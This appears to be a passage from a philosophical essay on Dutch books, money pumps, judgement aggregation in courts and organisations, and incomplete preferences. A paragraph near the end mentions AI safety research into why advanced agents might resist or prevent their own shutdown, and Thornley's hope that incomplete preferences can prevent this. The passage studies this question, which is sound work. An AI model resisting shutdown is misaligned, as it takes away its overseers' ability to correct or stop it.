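| Christensen | Loses $3 | Wins $1 |
| His wife | Wins $2 | Loses $2 |
| Joint account | Loses $1 | Loses $1 |

Christensen saw nothing irrational in either forecast, and no general reason why a husband and wife should agree about the weather. The bookie can exploit the couple even when their forecasts agree if the husband suspects that his wife is too pessimistic and would not change his own forecast on hearing hers, because the bookie can then offer him a side bet on what she thinks.

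His real target was a set of arguments about one person at different times. Suppose someone is 40% confident that a rover will launch and 30% confident that it will land. She should be 75% confident that it will land if it launches, since 30 is 75% of 40. The rule of conditionalization tells her to become 75% confident of a landing when she learns that the rover has launched. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books (2016)* describes the rule as indispensable to almost every scientific use of the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty.

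Suppose a bookie knows that the bettor's confidence in a landing will be only 50% after a launch. Before the launch, she will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the rover lands and refunds her money if it never launches. After a launch, she will sell the bet back for $50, losing $25 whether or not the rover lands. To make money even without a launch, the bookie adds a side bet on which the bettor wins $6 if the rover launches and loses $4 if it does not. She considers this fair because she thinks a launch is 40% likely. In total, she loses $19 if the rover launches and $4 if it does not.

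Christensen pointed out that this scheme has the same structure as the one against him and his wife, with a later self in place of the spouse. He argued that since the couple's loss does not show that their opinions ought to agree, a loss in this scheme does not show that a person's earlier and later opinions must fit together. He did not extend this argument to Dutch books made against one person at one time, like the one against the man with the two opinions about the rover.

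He had similar doubts about reflection, the principle that people's present opinions should match those they expect to hold later. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller 2022) recounts an everyday case from the philosopher W. J. Talbott in which that principle goes wrong. You know what you had for breakfast today, and you expect to be less sure of it in a year. A bookie could in theory profit from the difference, but you have no reason to doubt now what you ate.

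### Must people who share money share opinions?

In 2013, the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom replied to Christensen that a couple with joint savings would be irrational to keep making such bets when they could easily talk first. He added that he and his wife discuss any large investment before making it.

Easwaran and Stern largely side with Rowbottom, but they think people are under pressure to be coherent only when they share a goal and can coordinate. If nothing the couple are doing depends on the weather, they can keep disagreeing about it. But if they are buying dinner, one might choose strawberries and cheese for a picnic while the other gets a roast to eat by the fire. They would do better to settle on a meal that suits any weather.

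Their political example more closely resembles a Dutch book. Paul and Mitch are congressmen from the same party. Paul thinks the stock market has a 2/3 chance of rising in March, and Mitch thinks it has a 1/3 chance. Paul does something that will gain the party a point in the polls if the market rises and lose it two if the market falls. Mitch does the reverse. The party loses a point either way, and Easwaran and Stern think they should have coordinated. But if the two men belonged to opposing parties, they would have no shared goal, and if the law stopped them from discussing strategy, the loss would not be a sign of irrationality.

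One might object that Paul and Mitch can agree on a plan without agreeing about the market. Easwaran and Stern answer that people making a plan seldom know which choices each of them will face, so they have to agree in advance on the odds at which a gamble is worth taking, and credences are what set those odds. This is a good reason for colleagues to adopt a shared working estimate, but it doesn't show that Paul or Mitch was wrong to hold a different one.

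The same account applies to Ann, Bea and Cal. All three would rather keep the $25, and they can talk to each other, so they have good reason to find a way of voting that avoids A-minus. But they have no shared goal by which to judge which of A, B and C is best, so the account gives them no reason to make the majority's preferences transitive.

Miller is less willing to treat two people differently from one. He compares all these cases to Byzantine failures, in which a faulty part of a computer network reports arbitrary values and nothing corrects the error. An ideally rational agent would have no such failures, so Miller sees no principled reason to count a Dutch book against one person but not against two. He doesn't think this ideal is a standard for human beings. The comparison works well for two diners who get different totals from the same bill, but it is less convincing for Christensen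 and his wife's disagreement about the weather, because they may have weighed mixed evidence differently without either making a mistake.

*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes that a person is incoherent only if they would accept bets that lose money however one interprets the claims the bets are about. The argument for the basic laws of probability passes this test, the argument for reflection fails it, and the status of conditionalization remains open.

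Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, ask which groups are safe from money pumps. They link this safety to a common prior, a single set of starting probabilities from which all the members could have reached their present opinions by learning different things. The members need not actually have started from the same probabilities. The exact link depends on how one defines a money pump for several people, and they give three definitions.

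### Three hats

*A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2009) describes a game in which a bookie appears able to exploit a group whose members start from the same probabilities, reason well, and share both money and aims.

Alice, Barbara and Carol put on hats in the dark. Each hat is black or white, decided by its own fair coin toss. When the lights come on, each player sees the other two hats but not her own. Six of the eight equally likely combinations include both colours, so in the dark each player thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the hats do not all match. Once the lights are on, at least one player must see two hats of the same colour. She knows that all three match only if her own hat is that colour too, so for her the chance that they do not is 1/2.

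The players share their money, but each can bet with it without consulting the others. While it is dark, a bookie sells them a bet for $3 that pays $4 if the hats do not all match. When the lights come on, he offers to buy the same bet from any player for $2. That is a fair price for someone who thinks the chance of a payout is 1/2, so the bookie expects to find a seller. If he does, the two $4 payments cancel out and he keeps $1 whatever the colours of the hats.

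The plan fails at the second bet. Suppose that everyone who sees two matching hats volunteers to sell, and that Alice sees two matching hats.

| | All three hats match | The hats do not all match |
|---|---|---|
| Alice volunteers | The group gains $2 | The group loses $2 |
| Alice holds back | The group gains $2 | Nobody sells, so the group neither gains nor loses |

If all three hats match, Barbara and Carol also see matching hats, so one of them will sell the bet if Alice does not. If the hats do not all match, Alice is the only volunteer and her bet loses. She thinks the two cases equally likely, so volunteering is worth nothing to the group on average, while holding back is worth $1. Barbara and Carol can reason the same way, so the three cannot all settle on volunteering whenever they see matching hats.

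Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010), in *The Puzzle of the Hats*, show that Alice should also hold back if the others volunteer only some of the time. If each of them volunteers with probability p when they see matching hats, holding back is worth p(2 − p) dollars to the group, and volunteering is still worth nothing. If the others never volunteer, she gains nothing by volunteering. All three can therefore settle on holding back, which leaves the bookie with only the first bet, which is fairly priced.

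We can also start the calculation from the chance that the bookie accepts Alice's offer. If everyone who sees matching hats volunteers, he is certain to choose her when the hats do not all match, because nobody else volunteers. When they do all match, he picks one of three volunteers at random. So if he buys from her, the probability that the hats do not all match is (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 3/4. She would be selling a bet worth $3 for $2.

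Bovens and Rabinowicz compare this to asking a friend to drive into town and bet on snow tomorrow. You may think snow is as likely as not and still refuse even odds, because the cold night that usually comes before snow would probably stop the car from starting. Your friend would then place the bet mostly on days when it was going to lose. A similar problem arises for a jury that acquits if any member votes to acquit. A juror's vote to acquit makes a difference only if everyone else has voted guilty, and those votes are evidence of guilt.

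In the later *Bets on Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) consider what happens if every player volunteers whatever she sees. No one can then change the result by holding back, so no one has a reason to do so. But a player who sees two different hats knows that the bet will lose, so she should hold back if there is any chance that the others will fail to volunteer. Like the plan in which Ann, Bea and Cal all vote to refuse every offer, universal volunteering lasts only while no one's choice affects the result.

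The bookie could make his second offer more attractive by accepting $3.80 instead of $4 if he wins. The players' best common policy of this kind would then be to volunteer about 5% of the time when they see matching hats, the rate at which volunteering and holding back are worth the same to the group. The bookie would sometimes find a seller, but not always, so he would still have no guaranteed profit.

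This reasoning cannot protect Christensen and his wife. Only she can take the second bet, so she cannot leave it to someone else, and the bookie's willingness to deal with her gives her no evidence about the weather.

Bovens and Rabinowicz use the game to test a version of reflection for groups. This principle would require the players in the dark to lower their probability from 3/4 to 1/2, because they know that one of them will soon assign a probability of 1/2 and will know more than they do now. But 3/4 is correct. The player who arrives at 1/2 still doesn't know the colour of her own hat, which both of the others know. Bovens and Rabinowicz suggest that group members should defer in this way only to someone who will know everything the others know, and no player in the hats game will.

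## Does an organisation that acts as one agent owe coherence?

The players in the hats game shared their money, but each formed her own opinion and placed her own bets. Appeal judges also form their own opinions, but their court issues a single judgment with reasons. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) complained that theories of adjudication left out the fact that these judges decide in groups. Their work on such courts led them to identify a way that three sensible judges can contradict themselves as a group.

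### Three judges and a contract

A claimant wants damages for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, describe a court whose judges hold these opinions:

| Judge | Was the contract valid? | Did the conduct breach it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
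| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts the first claim, p, and a majority accepts the second, q, but a majority rejects "p and q". The claimant wins if the court votes on the two issues and then applies the law, but the defendant wins if it votes on the case as a whole. Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit saw the same problem in many other groups that give reasons for their decisions, and called it the discursive dilemma.

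The court's difficulty resembles the cycle that Ann, Bea and Cal produced by voting, because no individual has made a mistake, but it is a contradiction between judgements and involves no preferences. The legal scholar David Cohen found eleven US Supreme Court decisions before 2010 with a related pattern, in which the court's votes implied that a precedent was good law, that it applied to the case, and that the court should not uphold it.

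### From commitments to consistency

List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue that some organisations are agents over and above their members, although they consist of nothing but people organised in a certain way. They start from a functionalist view of the mind and borrow a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this test, something is an agent if the best way to predict its behaviour is to work out what it ought rationally to believe and want. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

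1. An agent has to meet three kinds of standard. Its beliefs should fit the evidence, its attitudes should be consistent with one another, and it should act on them.
2. A court, company or political party makes commitments in its own name, acts on them and answers for them. If it accepts p and q but rejects "p and q", it cannot act on all three judgements, and nobody can tell what it is committed to.
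3. Majority votes on connected questions can produce such a contradiction even when every member is consistent.
4. The organisation must therefore sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject.
5. We then cannot read its view on each question off its members' views on that question, so to understand what it does we have to treat it as an agent in its own right.

Step 4 rests on a theorem that List and Pettit proved in 2002. When a group must judge several connected claims, no voting rule can do all four of these things: accept every combination of consistent individual views, always produce a complete and consistent group view, give all members equal weight, and satisfy systematicity. Systematicity means that the group's view on each claim depends only on the members' views on that claim, and in the same way for every claim. It is similar to Arrow's independence condition, but stronger.

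A group could give up completeness by requiring more than a simple majority. The threshold that prevents cycles among options also prevents contradictions among the same number of claims. For the court's three questions, the threshold is more than two-thirds, so all three judges would have to agree. They don't all agree on any of the questions, so the court would have no view on any of them. List and Pettit think an organisation that often had no view could not function as an agent. They are also reluctant to give some members more weight than others, because the group would lose some of the information spread among its members. They therefore give up systematicity.

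### Voting on the premises

The usual way to do this is the premise-based procedure. The court votes on whether the contract was valid and whether the defendant breached it, then applies the law to those results to decide liability. The defendant is then liable, and the court's judgment is consistent, although two of the three judges think the defendant should have won.

The procedure can produce a decision that more than a majority opposes. Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal are trustees of a charity that will open a shelter only if the town needs one, the charity can afford it, and the building is safe.

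| Trustee | Needed? | Affordable? | Safe? | Open the shelter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bea | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the charity follows the majority on each premise, it opens a shelter that all three trustees think it should not open. Pettit himself described a case with this structure. The charity's reasons are coherent, but its decision no longer responds to what any trustee thinks it should do.

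A conclusion-based procedure would keep the shelter closed but would leave the reason unsettled, because rejecting any of the three premises would restore consistency. A third method chooses the consistent set of answers that requires the fewest changes to the members' own answers. Here it produces a tie, because adopting any one judge's full set of answers would require four changes to the other two judges' answers, and no other consistent set requires fewer. The court would need another rule to break the tie.

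Kornhauser and Sager show why the premise-based procedure need not be more likely to reach the truth, an advantage that might have justified using it despite its drawbacks. Three experts must decide whether to recommend drastic cuts in car emissions, which the community needs only if severe warming is coming and new technology will not prevent it. The first expert believes both claims, the second believes only that warming is coming, and the third believes only that technology will not prevent it. A majority therefore supports each premise. But suppose the first expert is only 60% confident of each. If the two questions are independent, that expert should be only 36% confident that both claims are true. All three experts then think the community probably doesn't need the cuts, but voting on the premises still leads them to recommend the cuts.

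With other levels of confidence, voting on premises does better. Bovens and Rabinowicz proved that neither procedure is always the better guide to the truth, even if every judge is equally likely to be right about each issue. The choice depends partly on which mistakes matter most. Any majority that finds the defendant liable must also accept both premises, so the premise-based procedure produces a verdict of liable whenever the conclusion-based procedure does, and in some other cases too. It therefore clears fewer defendants who are liable, but it also leads to more wrongful verdicts against those who are not.

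For some decisions, it makes no sense to vote on reasons. Kornhauser and Sager imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food, and Lisa thinks the rib restaurant does. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but prefers the bistro because it is nearer. If they voted on reasons, they would go to the rib restaurant, because two of them think food quality matters most and two think the rib restaurant has better food. But two of the three want to go to the bistro, and Jane doesn't have to justify wanting a shorter walk.

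Lara Buchak and Philip Pettit argued in 2015 that problems with combining judgements bear on whether a group's rationality can consist in responding to reasons, as many philosophers think a person's does. *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* defends such a view, proposing that a group's beliefs should depend on the group's evidence and not on its members' beliefs. The theorem then does not apply, because it concerns ways of combining members' opinions. If the evidence in the contract case shows that there was no breach, the court ought to find none, however the judges vote.

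This holds a court to the same standard as a single judge, which seems right as an account of what the court should believe. But the three judges disagree about what the evidence shows, so they still need a procedure for settling that disagreement. If they vote, they face the same choice between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion.

### Should the state speak with one voice?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar demand of the state. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he argued that a political community should act on a single, coherent set of principles even when its citizens disagree about justice. He called this virtue integrity. For legislators, it means trying to make "the total set of laws morally coherent" (quoted in Marmor 2004, *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*).

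Dworkin supported the idea with examples of what he called checkerboard laws, such as one that bans racial segregation on buses but permits it in restaurants. Opponents of segregation should prefer this law to segregation everywhere, and supporters of segregation should prefer it to a complete ban. Yet the compromise seems objectionable for a reason beyond either side's disappointment. Dworkin argued that the reason is that the state has to appeal to a principle to justify one half of the law and reject that principle to justify the other.

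Robert Westmoreland denies that only integrity can explain what is wrong with such laws. If a state segregates restaurants but not buses, a customer whom a restaurant turns away because of her race can complain about segregation without mentioning buses. Segregating the buses too would make the state's laws more coherent and leave her worse off.

Compromise can also be a fair way to deal with disagreement. Suppose half of a parliament wants to ban gambling and the other half wants to let adults gamble, so they agree to allow lotteries and ban casinos. Neither side could derive this law from its principles. It would look unprincipled if one legislator had written it, but the members can truthfully say that citizens disagree and that each side got part of what it wanted. Insisting on a single principle would give one side a complete victory. Marmor goes further and argues that legislative integrity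 is not an important ideal at all. The checkerboard law is harder to defend than the gambling law because it sacrifices people's equal standing to reach a deal.

Kornhauser and Sager point out that Dworkin asks for consistency in the results of decisions over time, while Pettit asks for consistency in the reasons behind each decision. Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, works alone, whereas Pettit thinks a group may impose a burden on its members only if it has openly debated and accepted principles that require that burden.

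Kornhauser and Sager argue that Pettit's demand must extend beyond a single decision. Suppose a council builds a bypass because the roads are congested and it has plenty of money, then introduces a toll because the roads are congested and it is short of money. If its finances have not changed, the council is giving drivers who object to the toll a reason it rejected when it built the bypass. To meet this demand, the council would have to keep its reasons consistent across all its laws, and perhaps across elections. But legislatures mostly pass one law at a time, under rules of debate that do not separate reasons from results.

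A further problem arises when legislators act for other people. Suppose two-thirds of citizens want to relax a restrictive abortion law, all because they think it violates gender equality. Two-thirds of their representatives also want to relax it, but half of those cite equality and the other half cite personal autonomy. If the legislature votes on each reason separately, both lose by two to one, and the restrictive law stays. Voting this way keeps the representatives from contradicting themselves, but it denies citizens a change that two-thirds of them wanted for the same reason.

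In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) proposed that even courts should decide case by case how to handle the paradox, with the judges first voting on which method to use. The judges would discuss whether the result or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are. This seems sensible, though a judge who can see which side would win under each method may choose the method for that reason.

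### Who controls the group's opinions?

Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, argues that tactical voting undermines the case for group agents. In his example, a university committee grants tenure only to someone who is good at both research and teaching. One member thinks the candidate is good at both, another thinks she is good only at research, and the third only at teaching. Under the premise-based procedure, they vote on her research and her teaching separately. If they vote honestly, she wins a majority on each and gets tenure. But the two members who oppose tenure can each vote no on both questions, and she is then rejected, just as she would be in a direct vote on tenure. If these two care more about recording their true opinions of her work than about the outcome, they will vote honestly. Moen concludes that the members' aims determine the result, so we should explain it without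 a group agent.

Tactical voting can even commit a group to a claim that nobody in it believes. In another of Moen's examples, all three members of a political party accept that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. But two of them oppose policies to reduce emissions, so they vote against every claim that would support those policies, including this one. The party officially denies something that all its members believe. If we treated the party as one mind, we would look for evidence that had misled it and find none.

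List and Pettit suggest that groups could encourage honesty by building a culture in which members approve of sincere voting. Moen replies that this works only if members know one another's real opinions, want one another's approval, and get it for being honest. Two members who have voted tactically for the same result are unlikely to disapprove of each other.

Another difficulty for step 5 of List and Pettit's argument is that an organisation can break systematicity for ordinary reasons. In the 1990s, the body that then set international accounting standards had three years to produce a core set of them or lose its authority. It adopted a standard on financial instruments almost word for word from its American counterpart, with little debate about the details. Systematicity would require the members' votes to simply reflect their views on what the standard contained, and the votes did not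 do that. But the members' worry about the deadline completely explains the decision.

Its successor, the International Accounting Standards Board, also failed to meet other conditions of the theorem. Two people chose the first fourteen board members largely because the members thought alike, so the board was never likely to face every possible combination of views. Some members also had more influence than others because of their forceful personalities. The theorem shows which conditions cannot all hold together, but a real organisation may already fail several of them, in which case the theorem implies nothing about whether it has a group mind.

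These objections count against step 5, the claim that we need group agents to explain what organisations do. They count much less against step 2, the claim that an organisation should not contradict itself. When Moen's voters vote tactically, their groups end up with consistent views. And voters who believed the party's statement about global warming can hold the party to account for it, whether or not the party has a mind.

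### To whom does an organisation owe consistency?

Step 2 combines two reasons for consistency. An agent with contradictory beliefs will have trouble achieving its own aims, and other people may rely on what it tells them. Sugden (2012) reviewed List and Pettit's book under the title *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, which raises the question of whether agency requires such consistency. Sugden's earlier work with Cubitt gives some reason to doubt that it does, because it showed that behaviour can be safe from money pumps without meeting the usual consistency assumptions. A company could therefore protect its money without ranking everything it might do.

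In some cases, only one of the two reasons applies. Suppose a family firm's sales department plans for rising demand while its purchasing department plans for falling demand. The firm may well be an agent by List and Pettit's test. The contradiction could cost it money, which gives the owners a reason to resolve it. But the customers have no complaint if the firm delivers every order on time, and the owners can reasonably leave the forecasts alone if reconciling them would cost more than it saves.

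Now suppose Ann, Bea and Cal jointly own a garage but have no company and no settled way of making decisions. They agree to be bound by the majority in each of two votes on letting it. Ann and Bea vote to promise the garage to one tenant from Monday, and Bea and Cal vote to promise it to another, also from Monday. Their promises give them a duty to whichever tenant they turn away, even if the three are not a group agent by anyone's definition.

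The accounting board is an example of how such a duty can arise in a real organisation. It adopted a common framework of definitions so that its standards would fit together. When critics pointed out that a proposed standard defined a liability differently from the framework, the board withdrew the proposal. But one of its published standards continued to use a definition very similar to the withdrawn one. The inconsistency is easy to explain, since nobody can keep all of a long set of rules in mind. However, more than a hundred countries adopted the board's standards, and companies listed in the European Union have had to follow them since 2005. People who had to apply conflicting definitions could fairly complain that the board had not done what its framework led them to expect.

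Agency still matters, because a company whose staff come and go can keep a ten-year promise only if it has some way of holding to its earlier decisions. But agency is then a condition for making certain promises and only a weak source of the duty to keep them. On Pettit's account, a group becomes an agent by adopting procedures that keep its views consistent. Before it adopts them, there is no group agent to owe anything, so the reason for adopting them has to come from the members or the people they deal with. *Is Our Group An Agent?* argues that many businesses and civil society organisations would find List and Pettit's model unattractive. Those that decline to organise themselves that way still have to honour their contracts.

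If the duty depends on what an organisation has undertaken, it will be stricter for some organisations than for others. A court has undertaken to decide the cases before it and to give reasons for its decisions, so it must not leave the contract case unresolved, or find that the defendant breached a valid contract and still dismiss the claim. A university department can postpone a difficult decision until next term. A parliament can compromise on gambling, although it should not pass two laws that nobody could obey at the same time. None of these organisations has undertaken to rank every possible option.

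A company makes a different kind of mistake when it pays fees to trade in a circle, as the broker did with the clients' shared holding. Its shareholders have grounds to complain, because the directors agreed to look after their money, but the people it traded with do not, because the company kept its word to each of them.

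## Can an agent leave its principals' disagreements unresolved without being exploited?

A company's shareholders all want it to keep its money, so its directors can act on that wish without taking sides. An agent could try to act only on wishes that all its principals share. Suppose Ann and Bea appoint an agent who prefers one option to another only when they both do.

This agent's preferences are transitive. If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then Ann and Bea both do too. Each of them therefore prefers X to Z, so the agent does as well. But its preferences are incomplete. If Ann prefers A to B and Bea prefers B to A, the agent neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good.

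We can tell such a gap from indifference by making one option slightly better or worse. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars each will prefer the second if we take a dollar from the first. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Ann and Bea's agent is like the second person. If Ann likes A much better than B, she will also prefer A-minus, a slightly worse version of A, to B. Bea will still prefer B, so the agent has no preference between B and either version of A.

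A single person can have preferences like these. Mandler's *Economics without Preferences* (2025) describes people who have conflicting attitudes about a choice and approve a change only when all those attitudes favor it.

### Two swaps and a lost fee

Suppose the agent holds A for Ann and Bea, and A-minus is A with $25 less in their shared funds. Ann ranks A first, then A-minus, then B. Bea ranks B first, then A, then A-minus. A trader offers to swap A for B and then, if the agent accepts, to swap B for A-minus. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997.

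| Exchange | Ann | Bea | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for B | Loses | Gains | Has no preference |
| B for A-minus | Gains | Loses | Has no preference |
| A for A-minus, by making both swaps | Loses | Loses | Prefers A |

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but if it makes both, Ann and Bea have paid $25 for something they already had.

The trader can't count on this. The agent might refuse either offer, and if it stops after one swap, the trader has merely given up B for A. The Upfront Money Pump was more reliable, because Mr S's preferences required him to pay. Gustafsson therefore uses these two swaps only to establish a principle of caution, and then argues from that principle against incomplete preferences.

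### Four offers to a cautious agent

He starts with the agent that has swapped A for B and then B for A-minus, which is irrational by his standard. He assumes that if a series of choices is irrational but the preferences behind it are not, at least one of the choices must have been a mistake. Swapping B for A-minus was not a mistake, because the agent could no longer have A and has no preference between B and A-minus, so the mistake must have been giving up A.

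He adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does later. So giving up A was a mistake even if the agent later keeps B. In general, an agent should not pass up an option if doing so might leave it with a soured version of that option and could not lead to anything it prefers to the original.

An agent who follows this advice keeps A and is safe from Chang's trader. But suppose another trader makes four offers and stops as soon as the agent accepts one. Ann prefers every version of A to every version of B, and Bea has the opposite preference.

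| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses, it may end up with | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep A for $25 | A less $25 | A less $50, or B | Accepts |
| 2. Keep A for $50 | A less $50 | B | Either |
| 3. Take B for nothing | B | B less $25, or A | Accepts |
| 4. Take B for $25 | B less $25 | A | Either |

Backward induction again starts with the fourth offer, where Ann and Bea disagree, so the agent may accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with B less $25, which is worse than B, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to B. The cautious choice is to take B. At the second offer, the agent is then choosing between A less $50 and B, and may choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost it $50 instead of $25, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers. It pays the $25, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all four offers.

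This argument needs more assumptions than the one against Mr S. One is that if a gap survives a small souring of one option, it also survives a small souring of the other. This is easy to grant here, because as long as Ann and Bea each have a definite preference, a small enough fee on either option won't change Ann's mind or Bea's.

The claim that later conduct is irrelevant is harder to accept. Suppose the agent always settles disagreements about B in Bea's favour, and knows this. If it swaps A for B, it will keep B, so caution seems unnecessary. Gustafsson replies that the swap is still a mistake, because the agent would do nothing wrong if it later took A-minus. One could answer that it would be wrong to abandon a settled way of breaking ties, but this denies decision-tree separability, the principle that only what the agent can still reach should matter.

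Gustafsson also considers the objection that nobody could form an opinion on every pair of options. He compares a rational person to a calculator, which does not store every sum but has a method for working out any sum. This deals with the limits of memory, but it doesn't help Ann and Bea's agent. The agent lacks a ranking because Ann and Bea disagree, and no method will produce one until somebody decides how much weight each of them gets.

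### Remembering what one has passed up

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley defends incomplete preferences with a policy. An agent who has turned down an option should never later choose anything it likes less than that option. Under this policy, Ann and Bea's agent may swap A for B, but it must then refuse A-minus.

Mr S could have protected himself by sticking to a plan, but only by turning down job C while still preferring it. Thornley proves that his own policy never requires an agent to turn down an option it prefers, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can predict its own later choices.

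1. The agent would not have gone on if it liked both B and C less than A. So it likes at least one of them no less than A.
2. Suppose the policy rules out B, because the agent prefers A to B, and so tells it to take C.
3. If the agent preferred B to C, then by transitivity it would also prefer A to C. It would like both B and C less than A, which contradicts step 1.
4. So the agent does not prefer B to C, and taking C goes against none of its preferences.

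In Ann and Bea's case, the policy only settles choices about which they disagree. It never overrides a preference that they share.

The requirement to know the offers in advance matters because, without it, the policy can forbid every available option. Suppose the agent swaps A for B, and a fire then unexpectedly destroys B. The insurer will replace it with A less $25 or A less $50. Both are worse than A, so the policy forbids both, though Ann and Bea would each prefer A less $25 to A less $50. The agent should then drop the policy, and the loss is due to the fire rather than to the agent's preferences.

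Remembering past choices also doesn't help an agent who passes up a gain. Suppose it starts with A-minus and can swap it for B, and then B for A. If it refuses the first swap because Ann would be worse off with B, it keeps A-minus when it could have reached A, which both principals prefer. Thornley's broader Caprice Rule covers this case. Under this rule, the agent should reject any plan if another available plan is at least as good by every measure the agent uses and better by at least one. It may then choose freely among the remaining plans. If each measure is one principal's ranking, the rule forbids any plan whose outcome is Pareto-dominated by that of another available plan.

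This leaves two outcomes in the series of four offers, and the agent pays nothing in either. It can keep A by refusing every offer, or it can wait for the third offer and take B.

### Keeping what one has

Mandler had proposed a simpler protection two decades earlier. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), he asked why people so often stick with what they have. He argued that unchanging but incomplete preferences could explain this behaviour, which behavioural economists usually explain by supposing that people's preferences change with their possessions. He returned to such choices in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005).

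As he explains in the *Introduction* to his later book, people can avoid harmful trades by exchanging what they have only for something they prefer, which means declining to swap options they can't rank. Ann and Bea's agent would then keep A when the trader offers B, and would also refuse all four of the other trader's offers. The rule is easy to apply, because the agent only needs to ask whichever principal likes the proposed change least.

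The agent's choices can look cyclic. It refuses A when it holds B, accepts A when it holds A-minus, and keeps A-minus when offered B. Someone who recorded only the results would see B chosen over A, A over A-minus, and A-minus over B. But the agent trades only when both principals gain, so it can't end up with something they both like less than what they started with. Mandler concludes that the problem is treating choices as preferences. In *The Rationality of Choice*, he argues that self-interest requires neither complete judgements about welfare nor transitive choices.

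He also claims that such an agent will never end up with something worse than it could have got by trading differently. This is true if the offers don't depend on what the agent holds. Suppose it ends up with X after refusing Y, which it prefers to X. Since it only trades for things it prefers to what it has, it must have been holding either X or something worse when it refused Y. It therefore preferred Y to what it held, and would have accepted the offer. But in the case where the agent must first take B to be offered A, Mandler's rule leaves it with A-minus.

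The rule also favors whichever principal prefers the starting point. If the agent begins with A, Bea never gets B. Other writers still find the rule reasonable. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, uses it to answer philosophers who deny that "better than" is transitive. He suggests that people may regard some options as incommensurate and can then sensibly keep what they have.

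*Choices without preferences* (2025) describes two ways to act on incomplete preferences. A conservative policy favours the status quo, as Mandler's does. A coherently arbitrary policy makes an arbitrary decision but fits later decisions to it. For example, the agent could toss a coin before the trader arrives and follow the winner's ranking from then on. If Ann wins, it keeps A; if Bea wins, it takes B and keeps it. This gives Bea an even chance at the start, but the loser may wait a long time to get anything they want.

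### Answering for the whole record

Under Thornley's policy, an agent who must choose between B and A-minus has to remember whether it once had A. Under Mandler's rule, it has to know which of the two it already holds. The Caprice Rule requires it to look ahead and then stick to the kind of plan it chose. In each case, two agents who can reach the same outcomes may have to act differently because they reached the choice by different routes. Decision-tree separability forbids this.

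Gustafsson would say that A is a sunk cost once the agent has given it up. This was a strong point against Mr S, who had only his own future to think about. Ann and Bea's agent also has to explain its trades to them. Suppose they ask for a list of the year's trades. The agent can defend the swap of A for B by saying that Bea wanted it, and the swap of B for A-minus by saying that Ann did. But it can't defend making both swaps to either of them, because each prefers A to A-minus. A therefore still matters when the trader offers A-minus, since the agent will have to justify the two swaps together.

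Ann might object that this does nothing for her. She prefers A-minus to B, and the agent won't get it for her because of something that happened last month. Ann does lose out, but her loss comes from the agent's decision to give up A on Bea's behalf. If that was unfair to Ann, the agent should have kept A. Undoing that trade for a fee leaves Ann worse off than if the agent had never traded, and gives Bea the option she likes least. Before any trading starts, Ann and Bea would each want the agent to promise not to make both swaps.

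The same reason applies if a new agent takes over halfway through. An agent who finds Ann and Bea holding B, and knows nothing about A, could accept A-minus without going against any preference they share. But Ann and Bea would still bear the combined loss of the two swaps, even though no single agent made both. They would want the new agent to read the file first. Attention to the past is therefore part of what they need from anyone who manages their affairs, rather than a fault.

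### A committee inside one agent

Thornley was writing for AI safety researchers, some of whom had argued that any sufficiently advanced AI system would maximise a single measure of value, because others could exploit a system that didn't. He thinks this argument fails for systems with incomplete preferences, and hopes to use such preferences to design systems that won't resist shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends this approach with scales on which some differences in value are infinitely larger than others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) re-examines the assumptions in Thornley's account of why many agents would favour preventing their own shutdown, including transitivity and backward induction.

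Another part of the debate bears directly on Ann and Bea. In *Why Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth considered an agent who keeps a mushroom pizza when offered pepperoni, and keeps pepperoni when offered mushroom. He suggested thinking of such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with a veto over any trade, and saw nothing wrong with its conduct. Nate Soares, another AI researcher, later persuaded him that the committee's members could do better. Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

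In their example, two people share a pizza. One prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. The other prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. These are Ann's and Bea's rankings, with pepperoni as A, mushroom as A-minus and anchovy as B. Ann vetoes swapping A-minus for B, and Bea vetoes swapping B for A. Yet if both gave way, the group could move from A-minus to B and then to A, which they both prefer to A-minus.

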